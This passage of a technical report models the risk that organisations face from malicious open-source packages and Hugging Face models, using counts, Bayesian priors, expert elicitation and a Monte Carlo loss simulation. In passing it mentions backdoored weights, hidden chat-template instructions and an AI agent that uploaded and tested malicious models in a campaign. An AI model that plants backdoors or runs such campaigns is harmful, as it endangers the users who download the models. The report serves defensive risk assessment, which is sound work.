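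The counts are hard to use because each measures something different. Two of the totals below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* and BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes the count by Databricks, a data company. The others come from PyPI (2025), Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report*, Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* and Sonatype (2026), which sells a filter for package downloads.

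| Who counted | Period | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 2025 | 454,648 | Malicious packages on several registries |
| JFrog | 2026 report | 177,000 | New malicious packages on npm |
| Sonatype | January–March 2026 | 21,764 | Malicious packages, 75% on npm and 18% on PyPI |
| Databricks | December 2025–October 2026 | About 5,400 | npm packages that a second source also considered malicious |
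| PyPI | 2025 | Over 2,000 | Malware reports that PyPI processed |
| Rubrik Zero Labs | January–July 2026 | Over 400 | Supply chain incidents |
| Phoenix Security | January–June 2026 | 37 | Attack campaigns |

Sonatype's total of 454,648 packages is the largest but the least useful, because 56% were "repository abuse", such as spam links, and 28% were potentially unwanted apps, some of them empty. An analyst might compare the remaining packages, about 73,000, with a credential-stealing model.

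Even a perfect count of malicious packages would not measure an organisation's risk, because most of them are rarely downloaded. In the Databricks study, 7% of the malicious packages were legitimate ones that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the download exposure. An analyst would therefore learn more about risk from the few takeovers than from the many fake packages.

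### Compromised machine learning packages

Several takeovers have involved machine learning software. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, mention the 2022 compromise of a package that PyTorch depends on. The cryptocurrency-mining attack on Ultralytics' package followed in 2024. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, lists LiteLLM, the training library Lightning and the model server Xinference among recent cases. The best documented attacks are the latest:

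| Package | Date in 2026 | Time on PyPI | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| LiteLLM again | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes | – |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | 17 November | 31 minutes, then 8 minutes | About 150 (estimate) |

The malicious code in the Microsoft package ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates 150 downloads by multiplying the usual hourly download rate by the time the malicious version was online.

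This method probably overstates the exposure. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been about 258,000 downloads. The actual figure was less than half of that because many users had pinned an older version. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of installs automatically fetched the newest version. If the same share applied to Microsoft's package, 150 downloads would fall to about 70.

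To build a prior from these cases, we need to know how many organisations an attack reached and how many it could have reached. The March attack on LiteLLM reached 2,488 organisations, if we count each domain as one organisation. Suppose that a million organisations (an invented figure) install packages from PyPI and that an attack like this happens once a year. Each organisation then has about a 0.25% chance of exposure per year.

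All 2,488 organisations were victims of one attack, so they count as a single observation of how often such attacks happen. Entering them as a = 2,488 and b = 1,000,000 would be a mistake, because it would give the prior so much weight that 200 clean organisation-years would lower the estimate by only 0.02% of its value. A prior with a = 1 and b = 400 has almost the same mean but is far less certain. After 200 clean organisation-years, it gives an estimate of 1/600, or 0.17% a year.

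This figure probably still overstates harm, because exposed credentials do not always lead to a loss. Using the LiteLLM attack also raises the figure, because its exposure was large enough for researchers to investigate. If TechRadar's estimate is right, Microsoft's package reached at most about 150 of the million organisations.

### Do packages predict models?

Packages and models have much in common. Anyone can upload either to a public site under a name that resembles a trusted one. Gao and colleagues cite a flaw that let attackers re-register the names of models that others had previously published on Hugging Face, an attack also known from packages. Both packages and models can run code before the user has done anything with them, and attackers seek the same cloud credentials through each.

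The differences are large enough to change the estimate:

| Feature | Packages | Models | A rate borrowed from packages is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Often runs during installation | Does not run from a safetensors file | Too high |
| Updates | Nearly half of LiteLLM's installs took the newest version | Users may keep one version for years | Too high |
| Hidden components | The Transformers library brings in 305 other packages | A model rarely needs other models to run | Too high |
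| Attacks without malware | Demonstrated in research | Backdoored weights and hidden template instructions | Too low |
| Discovery | The first user reported LiteLLM after 79 minutes | A backdoor may go unnoticed for years | Too low |

JFrog's 2026 report counts 177,000 malicious npm packages and 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. By this crude comparison, an analyst who had expected as many malicious models as packages would have overestimated the number of malicious models by a factor of about 360. Some of the gap may be due to differences in how long JFrog has been searching each platform.

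A more worrying difference is that none of the published counts of malicious models includes a takeover of a famous model. The malicious models found in November 2026 were new uploads from obscure accounts, like the 93% of malicious npm packages that hardly anyone downloaded. If models followed the same pattern as packages, most of the exposure would come from takeovers. But package takeovers spread so fast largely because of automatic updates, so a company whose software always fetches the newest version of a model should give the comparison more weight than one that stays on a fixed version.

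An analyst can build these doubts into the prior in two ways. One who believes that attacks reach organisations a tenth as often through models as through packages can multiply b by ten. The prior (1, 400) then becomes (1, 4,000), and after 200 clean organisation-years the estimate is 0.024%. One who is unsure whether the comparison holds can instead divide both numbers in the prior by the same amount, which keeps the mean but gives the prior less weight. Dividing (1, 400) by four gives (0.25, 100) and an estimate of 0.083%. Giving the prior less weight lowers the estimate only because the organisations' own record is clean.

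### Partial pooling

An analyst with records from several industries could estimate each one separately or combine them all. Separate estimates are too extreme when incidents are rare, and a combined estimate hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each industry's estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much data the industry has. Here is an invented example with 200 organisation-years from each of four industries:

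| Industry | Incidents | Separate estimate | Fully pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Health care | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Finance | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Software | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The last column uses the gamma–Poisson formula with a prior of (1, 200), estimated from the data. The average is one incident per industry. If all four industries had the same rate, the variance of the counts would also be about one, but it is two. The excess measures how much the rates seem to differ. With a gamma prior, the variance of the counts is the mean plus the mean squared divided by a, so a must be 1, and b must be 200 to match the average rate of 0.5%.

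Four industries are too few to measure that excess well. If the rates were identical, the analyst would be right to pool completely, yet chance would still split four incidents at least this unevenly about 20% of the time.

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the records, the analyst had no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than another. This is doubtful for industries, since software companies probably download more models than shops do, though measuring attacks per downloaded model would help. The assumption is even more doubtful for types of attack, since pooling backdoored weights with files that run code would base the estimated backdoor rate mostly on an easier attack. The two rates may also move in opposite directions, because attackers who lose one method may switch to the other.

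### Near misses

Blocked attacks are far more common than harmful ones, so they provide more data. Sonatype reports that its filter prevented 136,107 malware attacks on customers in the first quarter of 2026. The announcement doesn't give the number of customers, so an outsider can't turn this count into a rate per organisation. An automated system that requested the same bad package 50 times might also add 50 to the total.

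A company's own log is more useful. Suppose its scanner blocks 12 models in a year, and staff confirm that all 12 are malicious. If the scanner catches 90% of malicious models, about 1.3 others got through. With the example chain's figures of 30% for loading and 20% for loss, the company should expect 0.08 harmful incidents a year. It can make this estimate from one year of its own data, before anyone suffers a loss.

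The method assumes that the company knows what share of attacks it blocks. If the scanner catches only 50%, then 12 malicious models got through and the estimate rises ninefold, to 0.72 a year. The random variation in a count of 12 is only about 30% either way, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the scanner's catch rate. Attackers who test their models against the scanner first will not appear among the near misses, so a fall in blocked downloads could mean either that there are fewer attacks or that more attackers are evading the scanner.

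### When the rate keeps changing

Every method so far assumes a steady attack rate, but attackers respond to defences. Malware on PyPI fell significantly in 2025 as the registry tightened its controls on accounts and publishing, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* (2026) describes how attackers moved to platforms with lighter controls. The decline may have been brief, since OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found malware growing at similar rates on PyPI and npm in the first months of 2026.

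Registries also change their rules partway through a data series. After a spam campaign created more than 1,500 projects from over 250 accounts, PyPI stopped accepting addresses from the email provider involved. npm cancelled its older, long-lived access tokens in December 2025, but some attackers kept looking for tokens. The share of malicious packages that targeted them peaked at 22% in March 2026 and was below 5% from May, according to the Databricks study. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes an attack from the same month that needed no stolen credentials.

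AI also makes attacks cheaper. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, quotes Amazon's view that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. In the AI-run campaign of November 2026, an agent uploaded and tested malicious models within hours. If an upload costs almost nothing, an attacker can profit even when very few succeed, and past upload rates become a poor guide to future ones.

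Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models as new incidents and test results arrive, because data are sparse and conditions change quickly. One way to do this is to discount old data. Suppose an analyst has 200 organisation-years from each of the last five years, with 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 incidents, and halves the weight of the data for each year of age. Using the Jeffreys prior:

| Data used | Weighted incidents | Weighted organisation-years | Estimate | 90% range |
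|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five years equally | 5 | 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.23% to 0.98% |
| Weight halved each year | 3.75 | 387.5 | 1.1% | 0.39% to 2.1% |
| Latest year only | 3 | 200 | 1.75% | 0.54% to 3.5% |

Discounting doubles the estimate, which is sensible if attacks are really increasing. It also widens the range, because the estimate relies on less data. The top of the range is about four times the bottom with equal weights, and more than six times with the latest year alone. From five incidents, the analyst can't tell whether the rise from one to three was a trend or chance.

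Discounting older data makes a clean record less reassuring. The 40 companies with five clean years had a bound of 1.5%. Halving the weight of their data each year leaves 77.5 organisation-years and raises the bound to 3.9%. The discounted total can never exceed 80 organisation-years, so the bound will never fall below 3.75%, however long the companies stay clean.

If the analyst knows what changed, splitting the data at that point is better than discounting all of it smoothly. PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have avoided every attack in the table of 2026 takeovers, since none lasted three hours. A company that adopts this rule should treat its earlier record as evidence about a different exposure. The benefit could shrink if attackers learn to keep their code inactive for the first few days.

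### More scanning looks like more attacks

The number of attacks people find is the number that happened multiplied by the share they detected. If researchers find 30 malicious models one year and 60 the next, attacks may have doubled, or a better scanner may have raised the detected share from 30% to 60%.

Detection has improved on PyPI. PyPI (2024) describes a new channel for selected researchers to report malware, and a web form open to any registered user. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and Larson puts the number at more than 2,800 for roughly the year to mid-2026. The increase could come from more malware, more people looking for it, or more people reporting the same malware. The March attack on LiteLLM alone produced 13 reports.

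Claims about the trend therefore disagree. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* (2026) bases its headline figure on ReversingLabs' detections in 2025, and JFrog reports a 451% rise on npm. But Sonatype's total for the first quarter of 2026 was 81% below its 2025 quarterly average, perhaps because there was less spam. In its next quarterly index, summarised in Intelligence Community News' *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*, Sonatype warns that the number of malicious packages cannot serve as a risk model by itself.

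Counting campaigns or attackers instead of packages removes some of this noise. In the Databricks study, the monthly number of malicious packages varied fifteenfold, and a single campaign produced 78% of August's malicious versions. When the researchers counted each campaign as one actor, the rate per package published was steady. Phoenix Security also counts campaigns, but reports an increase from 14 in all of 2025 to 37 in the first half of 2026.

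Both could be right, because the Databricks data begin in December 2025 and would miss a jump that happened just before. Databricks also divided by the number of packages published, while Phoenix Security used a raw count. Phoenix Security, which began collecting in June 2024, may simply have become better at finding campaigns. The Databricks rate is the safer choice for a prior, because it adjusts for registry growth and includes only findings with a second source.

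Attackers are also becoming harder to count. Unit 42 points out that the code for one self-spreading attack is now public, so two similar attacks may come from different people.

A more direct test would be to run the same scanner on samples of uploads from different years. If this year's scanner finds twice as many malicious models per million in this year's uploads as in last year's, better scanning can't explain the difference. The samples would have to include models that the hub has since removed, which only the hub can supply. Without them, the older uploads would look cleaner than they were.

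## What expert estimates add

When an organisation has recorded few or no attacks, its estimated attack rate depends heavily on the analyst's prior. The analyst can set that prior through structured elicitation, a set of procedures for collecting several experts' judgements as numbers and combining them. Experts can also estimate factors that no log records, such as the share of attackers who test their models against a scanner before uploading them.

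### From a question to a combined estimate

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, ran a two-hour pilot with security experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe how it worked:

1. **Ask a precise question.** The experts estimated the probability that criminals would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, assuming that a particular puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The puzzles came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and one involved a flaw in loading pickle files. The researchers supplied a starting figure of 25% for criminals working without a model.
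2. **Collect private answers.** Each expert had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and enter an estimate with a short reason.
3. **Discuss.** The experts read each other's answers and talked about them for five minutes.
4. **Collect revised answers.** They had another two and a half minutes to change their estimates.
5. **Aggregate.** The researchers averaged the final answers.

These steps follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In the full version, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Experts first answer privately so that a confident speaker can't pull the whole group towards one number. They then meet to share evidence and clear up the wording, but they don't have to agree at the end.

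On average, the experts raised the 25% to between 30% and 35% for the language models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Individual answers varied widely, and the researchers had to exclude two experts who had misread the question. A participant in the forum discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* likewise reports that experts interpret even very narrow questions differently.

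### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 with 272 AI experts. Traditional Delphi studies aim for consensus, but the IDEA protocol, a modified version, does not. Both usually weight every expert's final answer equally.

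Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) applies the model to security experts and gives an example of a seed question: how many new types of ransomware appeared in the last year?

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. For each seed question, an expert usually states three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities p = 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a share s of the true answers falls in each bin, then over N questions:

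T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

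This invented example uses ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05. The experts also estimate how many of every million models a company downloads are malicious.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
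| Performance weight | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Malicious models per million | 200 | 500 | 10,000 |

Weighting the experts equally gives about 3,600 malicious models per million, and weighting them by performance gives about 255. With the example chain's other values unchanged, the first estimate implies one harmful incident every 31 years, and the second implies one every 440 years. Expert C, whose ranges were the narrowest and missed six of the ten true answers, accounts for 93% of the equally weighted average. A geometric mean would give 1,000 per million without any seed questions, so the choice of average can matter as much as the choice of weights.

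With only ten seed questions, one more range containing the true answer could have tripled B's calibration score and raised B's weight from 18% to 41%. The scores are even less reliable when the questions are related. If all ten were about malicious packages in the same year, one spam campaign could push every answer above every expert's range. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. He estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were only as informative as 11 to 13 independent ones.

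Evidence is mixed on whether performance weights justify the extra work. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But that comparison favours Cooke's method, because it scored the weights with his own formula and on the same seed questions used to set them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. A company without good seed questions could reasonably use equal weights, as long as it checks how much the result depends on its most extreme expert.

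### SaferAI's nine attack models

The fullest public example of expert elicitation in cyber risk is SaferAI's study of December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI helps attackers in nine scenarios. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the method in six steps:

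1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Split each into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as a set of hacking puzzles.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

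The researchers broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Experts estimated the probability of completing each step if the previous step succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The nine made two rounds of estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason. Such a study takes weeks or months, so the researchers used a language model for the estimates in the other eight scenarios.

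They represented each scenario as a Bayesian network and sampled it by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random and used that expert's estimates for every factor. Suppose one expert expects ten attacks a year at $1 million each and another expects one at $100,000. Their expected annual losses are $10 million and $100,000, which average $5.05 million. Mixing one expert's frequency with the other's damage in half of the runs would lower the average to about $3 million, because the first expert's two high estimates would be multiplied together less often.

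None of the nine scenarios is a supply chain attack. Besides the two ransomware scenarios, they cover invoice fraud by phishing, data theft with bought passwords, the theft and sale of login details, denial of service, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage. The closest connection is the Cloud Hopper campaign, a historical example in the espionage scenario, in which attackers broke into IT service providers to reach their clients. The study models criminals and governments that use AI as a tool, not companies that download a malicious model, so its estimates can't supply any factor in the chain for malicious models. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

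### Where the experts disagreed

The study's findings about disagreement are more useful here than its dollar figures. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. A panel on malicious models would probably also disagree more about the number of malicious uploads and the size of losses than about the chance that a file passes a scanner.

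Experts who know that they disagree with the group should arguably give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues measured this as the correlation between how wide an expert's ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A high correlation doesn't mean an expert is accurate, since the whole group may be wrong. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure supplied for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert hadn't taken that figure into account.

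### Language models as simulated experts

For the simulated panel, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the differences compounded, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

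The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model and would tend to share its mistakes.

Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the average. The study used the PERT formula for quantities, so a higher maximum raises the average. If one estimator gives a most likely value of 2 and a range from 1 to 50, the average is 9.8. If another gives the same most likely value but a range from 1 to 5, the average is 2.3. Murray and colleagues think this effect helps explain why the AI of 2025 appeared, oddly, to reduce the risk from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had also reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

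The main argument for simulated experts is their low cost. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates and fast enough to repeat the exercise as threats change. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it promising that their estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still be consistently too high or too low. An estimator that always gave a third of the true frequency would correlate perfectly with it and understate every risk by a factor of three.

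Seed questions can reveal that kind of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models. The weights helped most when the panel included unreliable models, and simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong. The seed questions should have answers that became known only after the models were trained, because a model that has memorised the answers would look better calibrated than it is.

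### Are security experts calibrated?

In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend training security staff to estimate ranges. For each fact on a list, trainees give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. They then count how many ranges were right and try again. A well-calibrated person gets eight or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, so a single score of eight is weak evidence of poor calibration. The same person would get five or fewer only about once in 600 tests, so a trainee with that score should give wider ranges.

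*How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) accepts that training can remove bias but says it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Few published studies compare security experts' forecasts with what later happened, so nobody can say with much confidence how well calibrated those forecasts are.

Studies of other professions reviewed in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) suggest that even experienced experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their errors. Expert bridge players, for example, get feedback after every hand. A security analyst who investigates scanner alerts may learn within hours which ones were false. But no one gets regular feedback on hostile backdoored weights, because there is no confirmed case to learn from.

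### From common questions to rare attacks

An expert could predict next year's ransomware counts well and still know very little about backdoored models. This is the main objection to relying on calibration tests, and it also applies to performance weights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* records a similar concern about whether forecasting skill extends to technical and novel subjects.

Waiting for the outcome seldom shows whether a risk estimate was right. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% likely at the lower rate and 86% likely at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly help to choose between them.

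One way to make expert estimates of a rare event easier to check is to ask about its parts. Nobody can soon check an estimate of one harmful incident in 500 years, but an analyst can check a forecast of how many malicious uploads a scan will find next quarter, or how many test files will get past a company's scanner. This works well for files that run code. It works less well for backdoored weights, because estimates of the number of attackers, the most important factor, remain unchecked.

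The test is also better for identifying which experts' estimates to discount than which to believe. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only 40% of the known answers, the analyst has little reason to trust that expert's ranges on harder questions. A high score shows only that the expert can judge uncertainty on familiar questions.

Defenders of expert elicitation can also point out that a company has to set its security budget anyway, and without an expert panel the budget will rest on one person's unrecorded guess. That is a good reason to ask experts, but not to treat their answers as precise.

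There is little direct evidence that experts who are well calibrated on seed questions are also well calibrated on rare attacks. The 45-case comparison of Cooke's weights did not test this. A fairer test would set the weights on half of the seed questions and score them on the other half, but even that would cover only questions with known answers. For now, an analyst should treat a panel's estimate as a small amount of data, because nine experts who have read the same reports do not provide nine independent observations. For a panel average of 0.25% a year, a gamma prior of (1, 400) is therefore better than (10, 4,000), which has the same mean but counts as ten times as much data.

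### A question that somebody could score

A question about malicious models is useful for scoring only if two people who disagree about the answer would later accept the same result. One version might read:

> An organiser will collect the first 100,000 public model repositories created on Hugging Face from 1 March 2027, including every version published in a repository's first 30 days. How many of these repositories will two reviewers confirm as malicious by 31 July 2027? What values do you think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below?

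The organiser would publish these rules with it:

- The reviewers read every file flagged by any of three named scanners, whose versions stay fixed throughout.
- A repository counts if both reviewers, working separately, conclude that someone built its code, files or chat template to harm users.
- Identical copies from one account count once, and openly labelled security tests do not count.

Fixing the scanners' versions prevents an update during the study from raising the count. Collecting every version of each repository lets the organiser include repositories that Hugging Face removes within hours and those that become dangerous days after the first upload, as Mir2k's did. The experts could start from ModelShield's 41 findings among 105,000 uploads in spring 2026, though those findings came from a different scanner and under different rules.

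Suppose an expert answers 2, 15 and 80, and the reviewers confirm 90. One miss is weak evidence of how well the expert estimates, so the organiser should ask several such questions about different hubs, file types and months. A single large campaign could still affect several of the answers at once, which is the problem Calleo describes.

The count would not include backdoored weights. The organiser could add a question on detection by secretly backdooring 50 models and asking the experts how many a named detector will find. The result would test their knowledge of the detector, but not their estimates of how many attackers publish such models.

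## A worked simulation of annual loss

A fictional logistics company downloads 2,000 new model repositories a year from Hugging Face and checks each one with a scanner. Its eight teams use the models to read invoices, sort emails and forecast demand. The company is worth $200 million, which is the most it can lose. Its managers want to know how much malicious models are likely to cost in a year and whether to pay for more protection.

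The main calculation covers models that run code on the company's machines. Backdoored weights and chat templates need separate chains, but they matter again when the company compares controls.

### Choosing the inputs

For each uncertain input, the company picks a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It assumes the input follows a lognormal distribution, which also allows for values outside that range.

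| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories taken per year | – | 2,000 | – | Measured, from download logs |
| Malicious repositories per million | 1.5 | 12 | 100 | Borrowed, from scans of the hub |
| P(passes screening) | 10% | 30% | 90% | Borrowed, from scanner tests |
| P(loaded in a way that triggers it) | 10% | 30% | 90% | Judged |
| P(causes loss) | 7% | 20% | 60% | Judged |

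The low figure for malicious repositories is Düzgün's rate of 1.5 per million. The middle figure comes from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. After scanning 105,000 uploads in spring 2026, the researchers kept ModelShield running until 19 August and scanned another 224,164 models. In each scan, they found two models they call real-world malware, so the combined rate is four in 329,164, or 12 per million.

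The high figure is partly a judgement. Counting every model that ModelShield's developers confirmed as malicious would give about 440 per million. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a similar rate from a different detector, with 23 confirmed cases among 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models, or 295 per million. Many such models may be tests that would never cost anyone money, so the company sets its high figure at 100 per million. It also assumes that its engineers choose models as carefully as the average user of the hub.

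The company takes the size of a loss from Verizon's figures for paid insurance claims, so P(causes loss) must mean the probability of a loss big enough for an insurer to pay. The median claim is $83,000, and 2.5% of claims exceed $5 million. A lognormal curve through those two points has an average of $720,000 if no loss can exceed $200 million. The clean-up alone can be substantial. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, HiddenLayer told victims of the fake Privacy Filter to wipe the machine, replace every credential stored on it, and treat browser sessions as stolen even where they had not saved the password.

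### The Monte Carlo procedure

A simulation of this company would run as follows:

1. Draw one value for each of the four uncertain inputs. Treat any probability above 100% as 100%.
2. Multiply the four values by 2,000 to get a rate of harmful incidents per year.
3. Draw the number of incidents in one year from a Poisson distribution with that rate.
4. Draw a loss for each incident from the lognormal curve.
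5. Add the losses, stopping at $200 million. The total is one simulated year, and it is usually zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times with the same rate. The results form one loss exceedance curve.
7. Go back to step 1, draw new inputs and build another curve. Repeat this many times.

Steps 3 to 6 show how much annual loss varies by chance when the rate is known, and step 7 shows how much the company's ignorance of the rate matters. A simulation that drew new inputs for every year would give the right average curve, but it would mix the two kinds of uncertainty. In their cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues used a single loop, which captures only uncertainty about the inputs. They left out the two-loop version to keep the method simple, but they listed it as a possible extension.

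Rare incidents make simulation inefficient. Enríquez simulated 1,000 years for his example, which had about five incidents a year. For this company, 1,000 simulated years would contain about two incidents. Estimating the chance of a loss above $10 million to within about 10% would take roughly five million simulated years.

Formulas give the answer directly here. For a given rate:

P(year's loss > x) ≈ 1 − e^(−rate × P(one loss > x))

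The formula omits years in which several smaller losses add up to more than x. That hardly matters, because the company would have two or more incidents in only about one year in 42,000.

### The company's results

Averaged over their ranges, the four inputs are 27 per million, 36%, 36% and 25%. The averages are higher than the middle values because each range stretches further upwards than downwards. Since the company treats the inputs as independent, it can multiply the averages:

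average rate = 2,000 × 0.000027 × 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0018 incidents a year

The chance of at least one harmful incident in a year is about 0.17%, or one in 570. The mean annual loss is about $1,270. The 95th and 99th percentiles are both zero, because more than 99% of years pass without an incident. The 99.9th percentile is about $56,000 and the 99.99th is about $2.3 million.

The table gives points on the loss exceedance curve. The "low rate" and "high rate" columns use the ends of the 90% range for the rate found by combining the inputs.

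| Loss in one year | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate | Average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 570 |
| More than $100,000 | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,200 |
| More than $1 million | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 4,800 |
| More than $10 million | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 52,000 |
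| Mean annual loss | $18 | $310 | $5,100 | $1,270 |

The figures in each column vary by chance at a fixed rate, while those across a row differ because the rate is uncertain. Better data could reduce the uncertainty about the rate but would not remove the chance variation. The high rate is about 280 times the low one. The mean of $1,270 is four times the figure for the middle rate because it includes the possibility that the rate is much higher.

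A manager who needs one number for a budget can use the $1,270, but should see the range beside it. That range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the loss curve. The company also drew the inputs independently, which understates the risk if the models that pass the scanner tend to do more harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their risk models, which do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

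### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others at their averages.

| Input | Change | Mean annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories | 1.5 per million to 1 in 10,000 | $70 to $4,700 |
| P(passes screening) | 10% to 90% | $350 to $3,200 |
| P(loaded in a way that triggers it) | 10% to 90% | $350 to $3,200 |
| P(causes loss) | 7% to 60% | $360 to $3,100 |
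| Shape of the loss curve | Lognormal to Pareto | $1,270 to $2,060 |
| Source of the loss data | Verizon's paid claims to Cyentia's public records | $1,270 to $12,600 |

Prevalence has the largest effect. As it rises from 1.5 per million to 1 in 10,000, the annual chance of an incident rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 150.

Replacing the lognormal with a Pareto curve through Verizon's two points gives a tail index of 0.73, so the mean would be infinite without a ceiling. With the company's ceiling of $200 million, the average loss per incident rises only from $720,000 to $1.17 million. The chance of losing more than $100 million in a year rises proportionally more, from one in 1.6 million to one in 200,000. The chance of losing more than $1 million falls from one in 4,800 to one in 7,000, because the Pareto curve is lower than the lognormal between the two points they share.

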